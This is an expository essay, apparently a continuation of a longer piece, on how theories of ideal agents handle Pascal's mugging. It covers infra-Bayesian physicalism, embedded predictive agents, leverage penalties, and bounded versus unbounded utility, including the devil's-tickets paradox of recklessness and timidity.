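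Suppose the set contains every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.6. A ticket that costs $5 and pays $10 on heads has a worst-case expected value of (0.3 × 10) − 5, a loss of $2. The same ticket on tails has a worst case of (0.4 × 10) − 5, a loss of $1. The agent turns down both, whereas an agent with a single probability for heads would expect at least one to break even or better.

### Which programs a universe runs

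A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a set of distributions over pairs. Each pair combines a possible history of the physical universe with a list of what every program outputs. The list is included to represent the agent's logical uncertainty. The probabilities in a distribution may sum to less than one, which makes the mathematics easier.

The bridge transform works out from such a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If nothing in the physical universe depends on whether the answer is 63 or 42, then nobody has ever worked out 7 × 9 on a working calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

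A program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows the output. The agent's hypothesis allows an output of 0 with a 0 on the screen, or an output of 1 with a 1 on the screen, and leaves open which is the case. If the screen shows 0, the universe must be running the program. Otherwise, we could change the output to 1 without affecting the screen, and the hypothesis doesn't allow an output of 1 with a 0 on the screen. If the screen were instead blank whatever the output, the hypothesis would allow that change, so the program need not be running.

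In an intermediate case, a faulty screen shows the wrong digit 10 per cent of the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two possible outputs, the maximum probability that the program isn't running equals the overlap between the two resulting distributions over physical states. The overlap here is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.8.

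This test doesn't work for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses. Suppose a Bayesian gives a program's two possible outputs, 0 and 1, a probability of 1/2 each and expects the screen to be blank either way. Changing every 0 to a 1 makes the output certain to be 1. The Bayesian's hypothesis contains only the fifty-fifty distribution, so it doesn't allow the change, and the program counts as running even though it has no effect on anything. Kosoy concludes that on Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program is always running. The universe would always count as running 2 + 2, for example, and an agent that cares about which programs run would have almost nothing to influence.

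### How the agent finds itself

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines two versions of its program, one that raises its left hand on seeing red and one that raises its right. If the physical universe would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the agent's program with a red room as input. For a physicalist, that is all seeing a red room means, so the hypothesis doesn't need a separate bridge rule.

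This solves a problem that Kosoy illustrates with a towel thrown over the camera of an agent that uses Solomonoff's method. Every pixel goes black. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of the agent's input, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when this happens is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. The agent should therefore be seriously unsure whether the towel will alter the fundamental constants. A physicalist agent has to describe the exception in terms of physics, which takes longer because a camera is a complicated physical object with no special importance.

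Some short programs create vast populations only if the agent scratches its head. With the same change, these programs now have to describe the agent physically. This adds only a fixed number of bits, which Kosoy and Appel estimate at about the length of the agent's source code, so it cannot offset payoffs that grow like m↑↑↑m.

Kosoy and Appel also expect some protection from simulators who deliberately produce the agent's observations, because the true hypothesis no longer has to include a long bridge rule. They think attacks would still be possible, but that the false hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

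Kosoy and Appel doubt that an agent with Solomonoff's prior would discover all this for itself, even though its hypotheses include every computable one. A physicalist prior has to refer to the agent's source code, and an ideal Solomonoff agent has none because it is uncomputable. They argue that a highly intelligent agent of the traditional kind generally has long source code, so it gives physicalism a low prior probability and would need a lot of data to learn it.

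### Copies and influence

On this theory, it matters whether the universe runs the agent's program on a particular history, but not how many copies it runs. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined, and she supports this with the puzzle about computers with thicker wires.

The averaging argument for the leverage penalty doesn't apply to a physicalist agent. The argument spreads the agent's probability over all N inhabitants of a universe, but a physicalist agent is a particular program and could not have been one of the others. Suppose a hypothesis describes 3↑↑↑3 strangers whose lives depend on what the agent's program does. The agent doesn't have to explain why it is the decider and not one of the strangers, so its unusual position adds no penalty beyond the one for the hypothesis's length.

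A hypothesis matters more to an agent's decisions if the agent has influence in it. If a universe never runs the agent's program, the agent can ignore it because its choice makes no difference there. The agent can usually also ignore a universe that runs the program on every possible history, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* therefore predicts that physicalist agents will choose their actions based mainly on the hypotheses in which they have influence. A leverage penalty could still lower the prior weight of those hypotheses, but the theory gives no reason to add one.

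Kosoy and Appel limit what an agent is responsible for. Somebody could run the agent's program with false memories, and if it had to choose actions for those cases too, it could never trust its memory enough to learn anything. They therefore count an action as the agent's own only if the universe also ran the program on every earlier part of the same history, with the actions the agent would have taken. They describe this rule as tentative.

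### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. In the blank screen example, the hypothesis also permits the claim that the program is running. Kosoy explains that this is because any description of the universe may leave out detail. A theory of quantum fields could be correct but omit some finer structure that happens to run the program.

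An infra-Bayesian agent judges its options by the worst case. If it disliked a program, the worst case would always be that the program was running somewhere, whatever the agent did. Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle therefore requires that the agent's loss, the quantity it tries to minimise, never go up when more programs run. A loss function that violated this principle would have the same expected values as one that obeys it, so the agent couldn't act on such preferences anyway.

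Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience lowest and having both highest, though it may be indifferent between some of the outcomes. More generally, destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are.

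One reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe, and asked how the theory could describe human preferences. Kosoy answered that she didn't know. A year after publishing the theory, she still considered this the strongest objection to it, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

She and Appel had listed several possibilities. They thought the most plausible was that people are not perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. The theory could also be wrong. Or perhaps an agent can never rule out some kind of afterlife. That chance would make death better than the worst possible outcome, and someone who prefers death to suffering may give the chance more weight. Finally, we could accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this might do little harm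 in practice, because the agent would choose badly mainly when its only options were total destruction and something even worse. That is reassuring about ordinary decisions, but a mugging involves decisions about enormous numbers of miserable lives.

Yudkowsky's original mugger threatens to simulate a vast number of people and kill them. The threat gives an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle no reason to pay, because under the principle these extra people at worst add nothing. But the agent resists the threat only because it can't object to the creation of suffering people. If the mugger instead offers to create 3↑↑↑3 long and happy lives, the principle doesn't stop the agent from paying.

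*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the possibilities in which the physical universe contains as little information as possible about what programs output. In the blank screen example, this leaves only the possibility that the program isn't running. Agents can then dislike some programs and try to prevent them from running, so threats to create suffering people work again.

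Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair but expected it to interfere with learning in some way. A more detailed description of the universe should narrow an agent's uncertainty without contradicting what the agent had already concluded. With the repair, an agent that describes the universe in terms of tennis balls might be certain that a program isn't running, then find that the program is running when it describes the universe in terms of atoms.

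### Finite sets and bounded losses

Kosoy and Appel assume that there are finitely many programs, outputs, actions, observations and time steps. The loss function therefore assigns real numbers to finitely many possibilities and has a largest and a smallest value. The prior may cover many hypotheses about physics, but they all concern the same finite list of programs, so the expected loss always lies between these two values. Because the assumptions already bound the losses, the theory does not address the problem of very large payoffs.

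The limit on a loss function can still be very large. A loss function could weight one possibility 3↑↑↑3 times as heavily as an ordinary life, and an agent that gave that possibility a probability of 2^-1000 would still care about little else. The theory guarantees that the sum is finite, but the resulting decisions may not be sensible.

The divergence could return if there were infinitely many programs, a case that Kosoy and Appel planned to treat in later work. In the version that they set out, worst-case reasoning would not remove this risk, because it applies only within each hypothesis, and the hypotheses themselves are weighted by ordinary probabilities. An agent that is completely unsure whether the stranger is honest would assume he is lying and refuse his offer. But a hypothesis on which the stranger is certain to keep his promise still has a positive weight, which worst-case reasoning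 cannot reduce to zero.

They had not yet defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, though Kosoy told Filan that it wouldn't be hard to construct one resembling Solomonoff's. If such a prior gave a weight of 2^-K to a hypothesis under which the agent could save N lives, that hypothesis would contribute 2^-K × N to the expected number of lives saved, as it does under Solomonoff's prior.

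The theory does weaken some offers, because the loss depends on which programs run and not on how many times they run. The happy-lives family that made expected utility diverge repeats a single life m↑↑↑m times, and a physicalist agent could count all those repetitions as one life. If 10^20 bits are enough to specify everything about an eighty-year life, there are at most about 10^(3 × 10^19) different lives of this kind. So if a stranger offers to save a googolplex of people, almost all of those lives must be exact duplicates of others.

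Even so, 10^(3 × 10^19) lives are enough for a successful mugging, and the stranger could also offer longer lives, which can differ from one another in more ways. An agent may also value duplicates. Kosoy allows it to care about a whole society as one large computation, which it could value in proportion to the number of members, identical or not.

The loss functions that Kosoy and Appel construct place even less weight on numbers. For a selfish agent, only the best-off copy counts, so adding a billion slightly worse-off copies changes nothing. Kosoy said that a sum over programs would also be permissible, but that taking the best case seemed less extreme. In this theory, whether large numbers matter depends mainly on the loss function, and the prior does little to limit them.

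None of the theorems is about large payoffs. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists and that it preserves the agent's original beliefs about physics and computation. They also prove that a physicalist agent's losses match those of an ordinary agent when there is a sharp boundary between agent and environment, as long as nothing simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. They did not prove that the agent learns successfully. In the interview, Kosoy sketched a simple result of this kind, in which an agent that can do a free experiment to discover the true hypothesis should do as well as if it had known the truth from the start. This result doesn't apply to the mugger's listener, who has no such experiment.

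### Agents that predict their own actions

The theory of Meulemans and colleagues modifies AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of embedded agency. One basic limitation of AIXI is that its hypotheses are environments that respond to the agent's actions but don't contain the agent. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, had already defined a version of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour, but this agent still models itself as separate from its environment.

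In the newer theory, each hypothesis is a universe, which combines an environment with the agent's own policy. Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to its percepts (observations and rewards). The agent updates on both after each step, so its own behaviour can be evidence about the rest of the universe, particularly about other agents that resemble it.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that its twin will do whatever it does, it expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from cooperating and (0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. It is following evidential decision theory, which judges an action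 by what it would indicate as well as what it would cause. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed would defect, because defecting earns a higher reward whichever choice the twin makes. In a forum discussion of the same title, one participant described the paper's whole theory as a mathematically rigorous, embedded version of evidential decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior naturally leads to such reasoning. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because most of one agent's description can be reused for the other. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

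Each of this agent's hypotheses already specifies probabilities for its actions and percepts, so the agent doesn't have to search a physical universe for its own program, as Kosoy's agent does. But a program that computes a whole physical world must still pick out this agent's history from everything else in that world, so it still includes the bits that a bridge rule would need. The penalty for being in an unusual position therefore depends on how long the position takes to describe, not on how many other people exist. As in the example of the first inhabitant at the switch, someone with enormous leverage may be very easy to describe.

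Evidential reasoning could create a new kind of large payoff. Suppose a universe contains a googolplex of nearly identical agents, each of whom can give up five dollars to spare one stranger some pain. Each agent's choice affects only one stranger, so a leverage penalty doesn't apply. But an agent that reasoned evidentially and cared about all the strangers would treat its own decision as evidence that a googolplex of others will decide the same way. The averaging argument can't make this improbable, because everybody in that universe is in the same position. The agents in the paper avoid the problem only because each of them values only its own reward.

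### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives the actual universe a positive probability. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the universe keeps changing. The total error is at most proportional to the logarithm of one over the actual universe's prior probability, so doubling the length of the true hypothesis roughly doubles the bound on the error.

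This condition is hard to satisfy when the universe contains agents that reason about one another. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player's best response to everything on its list may not be on the second player's list. We can add it, but that changes the second player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy changes the first player's best response again, and so on. Soares's time-limited inductor, which gives zero probability to the universe that computes it, has a similar difficulty with only one agent.

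Meulemans and colleagues want a prior that covers every computable universe, gives simple ones more weight, and still assigns the true universe a nonzero probability (a "grain of truth") when that universe contains agents with the same prior. Agents that plan with such a prior aren't computable, so a list of computable universes leaves out the universes that contain them. One known way to extend the list is with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015.

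A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program can itself consult the oracle. Such a program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2 and then do the opposite. If the oracle always says yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always says no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. In this case it says yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

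With such an oracle, a list of universes can include some whose inhabitants plan over the same list. Earlier researchers used this to solve the grain of truth problem for agents that are separate from their environments. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, which they call the Reflective Universal Inductor. It can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor to predict one another. In the forum discussion, Cole Wyeth placed it roughly halfway between logical induction and his own work with reflective oracles.

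They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth eventually settle into what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is close to the best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. This shows that agents can reason consistently about a world that contains them. But the convergence theorem concerns the agent's own actions and percepts, and the agent can't use it to learn whether people it will never observe exist.

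### Rewards between zero and one

In this theory, every reward comes from a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1. Rewards in the distant future count for less, and the total is scaled so that the value of any policy is also between 0 and 1. This sets the payoff problem aside, as Kosoy and Appel's theory does, but with an explicit limit. If the agent gives the mugger's story a probability of 2^-100, the story can't change the value of paying by more than 2^-100, however many lives he mentions. Those lives matter to the agent only if they affect its own rewards.

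If we removed this limit, nothing else in the theory would keep expected utility finite. The theory's prior gives positive weight to every computable universe, including short programs that reproduce the agent's actions and observations so far, then give it an enormous reward. De Blanc's 2009 argument would therefore seem to apply, and the agent's expected utility would diverge. Discounting future rewards wouldn't prevent this, because the reward could arrive at the next step or grow faster than the discount reduces it.

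Solving the grain of truth problem makes it harder to avoid divergence by excluding hypotheses. An agent that wants to be sure of including its own universe has to consider more universes than Solomonoff's agent does, and the extra ones can also contain vast payoffs.

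## Changing the utility function instead of the prior

The formal theories of Kosoy and Appel and of Meulemans and colleagues keep expected utility finite by limiting how much can be at stake. Many people think such a limit is the right answer to Pascal's mugging. If a prior should only describe the world, as some critics of the leverage penalty insisted, then absurd decisions must result from a flaw in the agent's values or in the rule that combines those values with its probabilities.

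The way decision theorists define utility supports this view. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences among gambles behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function summarises the agent's preferences, and the theorem doesn't require two lives to have twice the utility of one.

Having unbounded utility then means that for any probability p, however small, there is some prize so great that the agent would give up a good outcome for a chance p of winning it. An agent that turns down a fixed tiny chance of any prize, however large, has bounded utility by definition. The mugger's listener might refuse because her utility is bounded or because she thinks larger prizes are less probable, and we can't tell which from her refusal alone.

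### The linear utility hypothesis

In 2017, a critic of *Pascal's Muggle* used the name "linear utility hypothesis" for the assumption behind most discussions of the mugging. Under this hypothesis, n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one, whatever else exists. The critic thought hardly anyone's preferences fit it. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 happy people for certain, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected population, but almost everyone would refuse it. It involves no extreme probabilities, so the usual reasons for refusing the mugger don't apply.

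Part of the reluctance may come from the thought of killing everyone alive today, which has little to do with how value grows with population. The critic's other example has a similar weakness. Most people would rather live out a normal life than repeat its best year over and over, with their memories wiped each time. That is good evidence that the value of a life isn't the sum of the values of its years, but someone could agree and still think that value adds up across separate people.

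One reader objected that our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. Saving 10,000 lives may feel no more urgent than saving 1,000, and on reflection we try to correct for this. The critic replied that overriding an intuition requires a reason, and that we have one here. Both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population, so valuing them very differently per life would require a strange bend in the utility function at exactly the present population. This is a reason to treat utility as linear over small ranges, but it doesn't show that utility is linear overall.

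### Two objections to the leverage penalty

The critic also argued that a leverage penalty can't be people's real reason for refusing the mugger. Suppose the sky has opened and the mugger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, a certain comet will appear next month. Most listeners would then be more willing to bet on the comet. But an agent with a leverage penalty is still almost certain that he is lying about the lives, so it has no reason to change its odds on the comet. The example is convincing as a description of how people think, but it doesn't show that they are right to think that way.

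The critic's other objection concerns ideal agents. Suppose there are N = 3↑↑↑3 copies of the listener, and a Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man asks one of them for five dollars. If she doesn't pay, he will kill all the others, none of whom has an experience like hers. An updateless agent doesn't consider which copy it is, so it has no 1/N factor to apply, and paying the five dollars seems to save N lives.

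A reader pointed out that this leaves out the impostors. Suppose a universe with N copies and no Matrix Lords is 10^20 times as probable as one with a Matrix Lord, and that impostors approach one copy in 10^10. A policy of paying then saves 10^-20 × N lives in expectation and costs 5 × 10^-10 × N dollars, or fifty billion dollars per life. N cancels out, as it does under a leverage penalty, even though this calculation doesn't assume one.

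The critic accepted this but argued in a second essay that we must also consider larger universes. In a universe of N² copies, N of them could meet honest Matrix Lords who each control N lives. The N² lives at stake outweigh the losses to impostors in the smaller universe. A universe with N² copies and only impostors favors refusing again, one with N³ copies and more Matrix Lords favors paying, and so on. Asking whether to pay is like asking for the sum of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The critic concluded that linear utility favors neither paying nor refusing, and that the original argument for paying mistakenly included only a few outcomes.

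An agent can stop the alternation by dividing each universe's weight among its inhabitants, so that universes with N² or N³ copies no longer count for more in total. But an updateless agent can only treat these shares as how much it cares about each life, so the leverage penalty becomes a form of bounded utility, like caring in proportion to measure.

### A lottery that is better than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano shows that unbounded preferences lead to contradictions even if the agent doesn't calculate expected utilities. He makes three assumptions about preferences among lotteries:

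- An agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is an endless series of prizes, and a coin flip between nothing and the next prize is always better than having the present one for certain.
- If we replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better.

The third assumption is a dominance principle. A lottery can illustrate why the three assumptions conflict. It gives a 1/2 chance of saving no one, a 1/4 chance of saving one life, a 1/8 chance of saving three, a 1/16 chance of saving nine, and so on, with the probability halving and the number of lives tripling each time. Every outcome can be improved by replacing it with a coin flip. "Nothing" becomes a coin flip between nothing and one life, "one life" becomes a coin flip between nothing and three lives, "three lives" becomes a coin flip between nothing and nine, and so on.

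Half of these coin flips yield nothing, so the chance of nothing is still 1/2. The chance of saving one life is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of saving three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on for every other prize. We have improved every part of the lottery and ended up with the same lottery, so it must be better than itself.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker dominance principle is enough for a contradiction. The principle is that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than nothing is itself worse than nothing, and a mixture of lotteries that are all better than nothing is itself better than nothing. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of saving one life, a 1/4 chance of losing three, a 1/8 chance of saving nine, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has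 a negative expected value, so the lottery is worse than nothing. But if we leave the first term on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first term and every pair have positive expected values, so the lottery is also better than nothing.

One way out is to say that we can't compare two lotteries of infinite value. But an agent that did so wouldn't care whether it had a 1 per cent chance of such a lottery and a 99 per cent chance of a billion years of torture, or those chances were swapped. Christiano thinks it is easiest to give up unbounded utility. He adds that people who really have unbounded preferences can't just reject them, and might do better to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities at all.

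### How far a leverage penalty avoids the contradiction

Christiano's proofs in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* assume that an agent has preferences over every possible probability distribution. A reader suggested that unbounded utility is acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough. Suppose the n-th prize is worth 2^n and the agent gives it a probability proportional to 1/3^n, so that the agent's expected utility is finite. To believe that it faces the paradoxical lottery, in which the n-th prize has probability 1/2^n, the agent would need evidence that multiplies its probability for the n-th prize by roughly (3/2)^n, which grows without limit. Evidence E can multiply a probability by at most 1/P(E), so no evidence could persuade the agent that it faces this lottery.

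Another participant said a leverage penalty was one way to get such beliefs. He suggested that a sufficiently naturalistic prior might make long games of this kind less probable than their short descriptions imply, although he called this a wild guess.

Christiano answered that his own beliefs already resemble the paradoxical lottery, at least when it comes to the number of happy people who exist. Our universe might be far larger than the part we can see, or a civilisation might last vastly longer by computing with almost no loss of energy. Each possibility seems to deserve a probability of at least a few per cent, and each could multiply the population by 10^100 or more.

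A leverage penalty is compatible with all this, because it limits only the agent's expected influence over those people, which is enough for comparing actions. But the agent can't use the penalty to decide which of two lotteries over whole universes it prefers, so Christiano's proof still applies there. This seems to be a problem even if nobody will ever offer the agent such a choice, because if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, learning that B is impossible doesn't make those preferences any more coherent.

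It may not save all of its decisions either, because correlated choices can have enormous stakes without giving anyone unusual leverage. Christiano gives the example of 3↑↑↑3 people all deciding whether to eat a sandwich.

Limiting preferences to lotteries with finitely many outcomes also avoids the proofs. But if a person might face infinitely many different choices in life, her parents' decisions about how to raise her affect what she would do in all of them, so the parents face infinitely many possible outcomes even if each of her own choices has only finitely many.

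### The devil's tickets

The problem is serious even without infinite lotteries. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 per cent of its current value.

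| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks very favorable, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily small chance of some enormous finite payoff above any certain payoff. A timid theory sometimes rules out even a tiny reduction in the chance of a payoff, no matter how much larger the payoff becomes. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

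The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. A finite number of slight reductions can lower the probability from 1 to any positive value. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if its values are unbounded and timid if they are bounded. Suppose the utility of n happy years is 1 − 2^(−n/M), so that every additional M years halves the distance to the upper limit of 1. If M is 1,000 years, the ticket for 10,000 years has an expected utility of about 0.99503 and the next ticket, for 100,000 years, about 0.99501, so the agent stops after the fourth trade. If M is 10^50 years, it stops after the fifty-first.

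We could also leave the values alone and change the decision rule. In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. As Beckstead and Thomas note, any outcome consists of many slightly different ones, and if we describe them finely enough, each has a probability below the threshold for ignoring it. They repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme best and worst parts of a lottery, except to break ties. But then a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

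*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post inspired by their paper, treats decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and says people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This may be the best description of what sensible people do. But an agent still has to decide when to set the tool aside, and in a series of trades like the devil's, that means choosing when to stop.

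### Whether the prior can prevent recklessness

A prior can't help with the devil's tickets, because Beckstead and Thomas stipulate the probabilities. In real life the probabilities aren't given, so an agent can adopt a prior in which the probability of having an effect falls in proportion to the effect's size, with zero probability for infinite effects. A participant in a later debate about recklessness called this a loophole.

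Such an agent can still take some long shots. If N people vote in a close election, one vote has roughly a 1 in N chance of changing a result that affects about N people, so voting may be worthwhile. The agent only rejects arguments of the form "you can't rule this out, and it would be enormously important". It needs a positive reason to think that the act has a particular chance of success.

Critics call this dogmatism because the agent's confidence seems to rest only on a dislike of the consequences. Some readers called the leverage penalty a patch for much the same reason.

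The defender answered that all learning depends on this kind of assumption. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If we began by treating every sequence of 100 results as equally likely, we must still give tails an even chance on the next toss. To learn anything, we have to favour simple patterns from the start, and we can't justify that from experience without arguing in a circle. We favour them because we couldn't act sensibly otherwise, and the defender thought we could favour small effects for the same reason.

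A reader replied that usefulness would equally justify a prior that favours simplicity everywhere except in one arbitrary case. The comparison is also imperfect, because an agent needs some preference for simple patterns to learn at all, but doesn't need a penalty on influence. The averaging argument is a better defence because it doesn't involve decisions, but it doesn't support giving infinite effects a probability of exactly zero.

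The defender replied that a probability of zero only describes how the agent will act, and needn't mean that something is inconceivable. But if probabilities only describe behaviour, we could also describe the same refusal by saying that the agent has bounded utility, and we would have no reason to call the prior the correct account. We can distinguish the two descriptions with a bet at ordinary stakes, such as the one on the comet.

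### What a bound costs

A bound has to be fairly low to stop the mugger. Suppose an agent values lives by the formula above, now with M as a number of lives, and thinks there is a 10^-20 chance that the mugger is telling the truth. His offer can't be worth more than about 10^-20 × M lives, however many he names. If five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the agent refuses only if M is below about 10^17. With an M of 10^30, the offer is worth about ten billion lives and the agent pays. A bound as large as 3↑↑↑3 lives would give no protection.

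But if M is 10^17, the agent values a future with 10^20 happy lives almost as much as one with 10^80. The choice of M, which the theory leaves open, also determines whether the agent takes the critic's gamble with humanity's future. An agent with an M of 10^17 chooses the certain 10^100 people, while one with an M of 10^103 prefers the 10 per cent chance of 10^102.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example of how an agent can behave near the upper bound of its utility function. Suppose the agent values 10^10 happy years nearly as much as any larger number. A coin flip will give it 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. It can raise the heads payoff to 10^80 years by accepting one extra second of misery on tails. The agent would refuse, because the extra second matters more to it than all the extra years.

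They also give an argument that doesn't mention bounds. It starts with a plan that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes the plan, if it succeeds, save 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which seems clearly better. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, and so on. After a thousand changes, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can prefer the original plan to this one only by rejecting at least one of the thousand changes.

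Bounded utility can even make an agent favor new long shots. In another of their cases, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but can't completely rule out forgery. Suppose M is 10^10, the happy past would amount to 10^12 good lives, and the chance of forgery is 10^-10. If the records are true, utility is only 2^-100 below its limit, and a benefit equal to a billion lives would add about 5 × 10^-32. If the records are false and history's good and bad cancel out, a benefit equal to one life would add about 7 × 10^-11. The second gain is still far larger after multiplying by the chance of forgery, so the agent should prefer helping one person if the records are false to helping a billion if they are true.

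The agent's best choice now thus depends on events that nobody can influence, in the remote past or in distant galaxies. With this formula, a known number of happy people elsewhere reduces the value of every option equally, so it doesn't change the choice. Uncertainty about that number can still change the choice, as it does in the utopia.

Utility also needs a lower bound, or the mugger can threaten torture instead of offering to save lives. The formula doesn't provide one, because it falls without limit when n is negative. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound especially hard to accept, since additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there have already been many. An agent close to such a bound would also gamble recklessly with other people's suffering, because more suffering would barely lower its utility.

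### When the two remedies agree

For ordinary choices, such as whether to save ten lives or a thousand, both remedies lead to nearly the same decisions as plain expected value. Under both, the listener should also refuse a stranger who offers only words, provided the bound is low enough.

The two approaches can disagree when the sky opens. Suppose a listener with an M of 10^10 and no leverage penalty now gives the stranger a one-in-a-million chance of being honest. His offer is worth up to about 10^4 lives to her, so she pays, and she would also accept a sensible bet on the comet. If she instead applies a leverage penalty and the story takes 100 bits to describe, the rule c/P(E) and the complexity penalty make the offer worth far less than one life, so she refuses. The bounded agent seems more reasonable here.

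The leverage penalty handles the long-term future better than a bounded utility function does. An early human with good evidence of her place in history can give full weight to 10^80 future lives, while a utility bound of 10^17 makes nearly all of them irrelevant. But the penalty does nothing about gambles in which everybody has the same influence, and it can only deal with infinite payoffs by ruling them out. A bound handles both, because it limits the value of any outcome regardless of how the agent came to affect it.

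The penalty also restricts what an agent can value. The example of the factory-farmed pigs shows that counting agents is not enough if creatures that make no decisions also matter. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises the possibility that this is an argument that only agents matter. Accepting that argument would mean adjusting one's values to make a sum converge, which people criticise when it is done to a prior.

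A little doubt about morality can undo a bound on utility, much as a little doubt about the right prior can undo a leverage penalty. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose that the agent and all the theories rank gambles by expected utility, and that the agent follows the theories whenever they all agree. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If even one theory's utility function is unbounded, the agent's is too.

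An agent could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most probable. It would then ignore every other theory, even one it thought almost as likely and under which far more was at stake.
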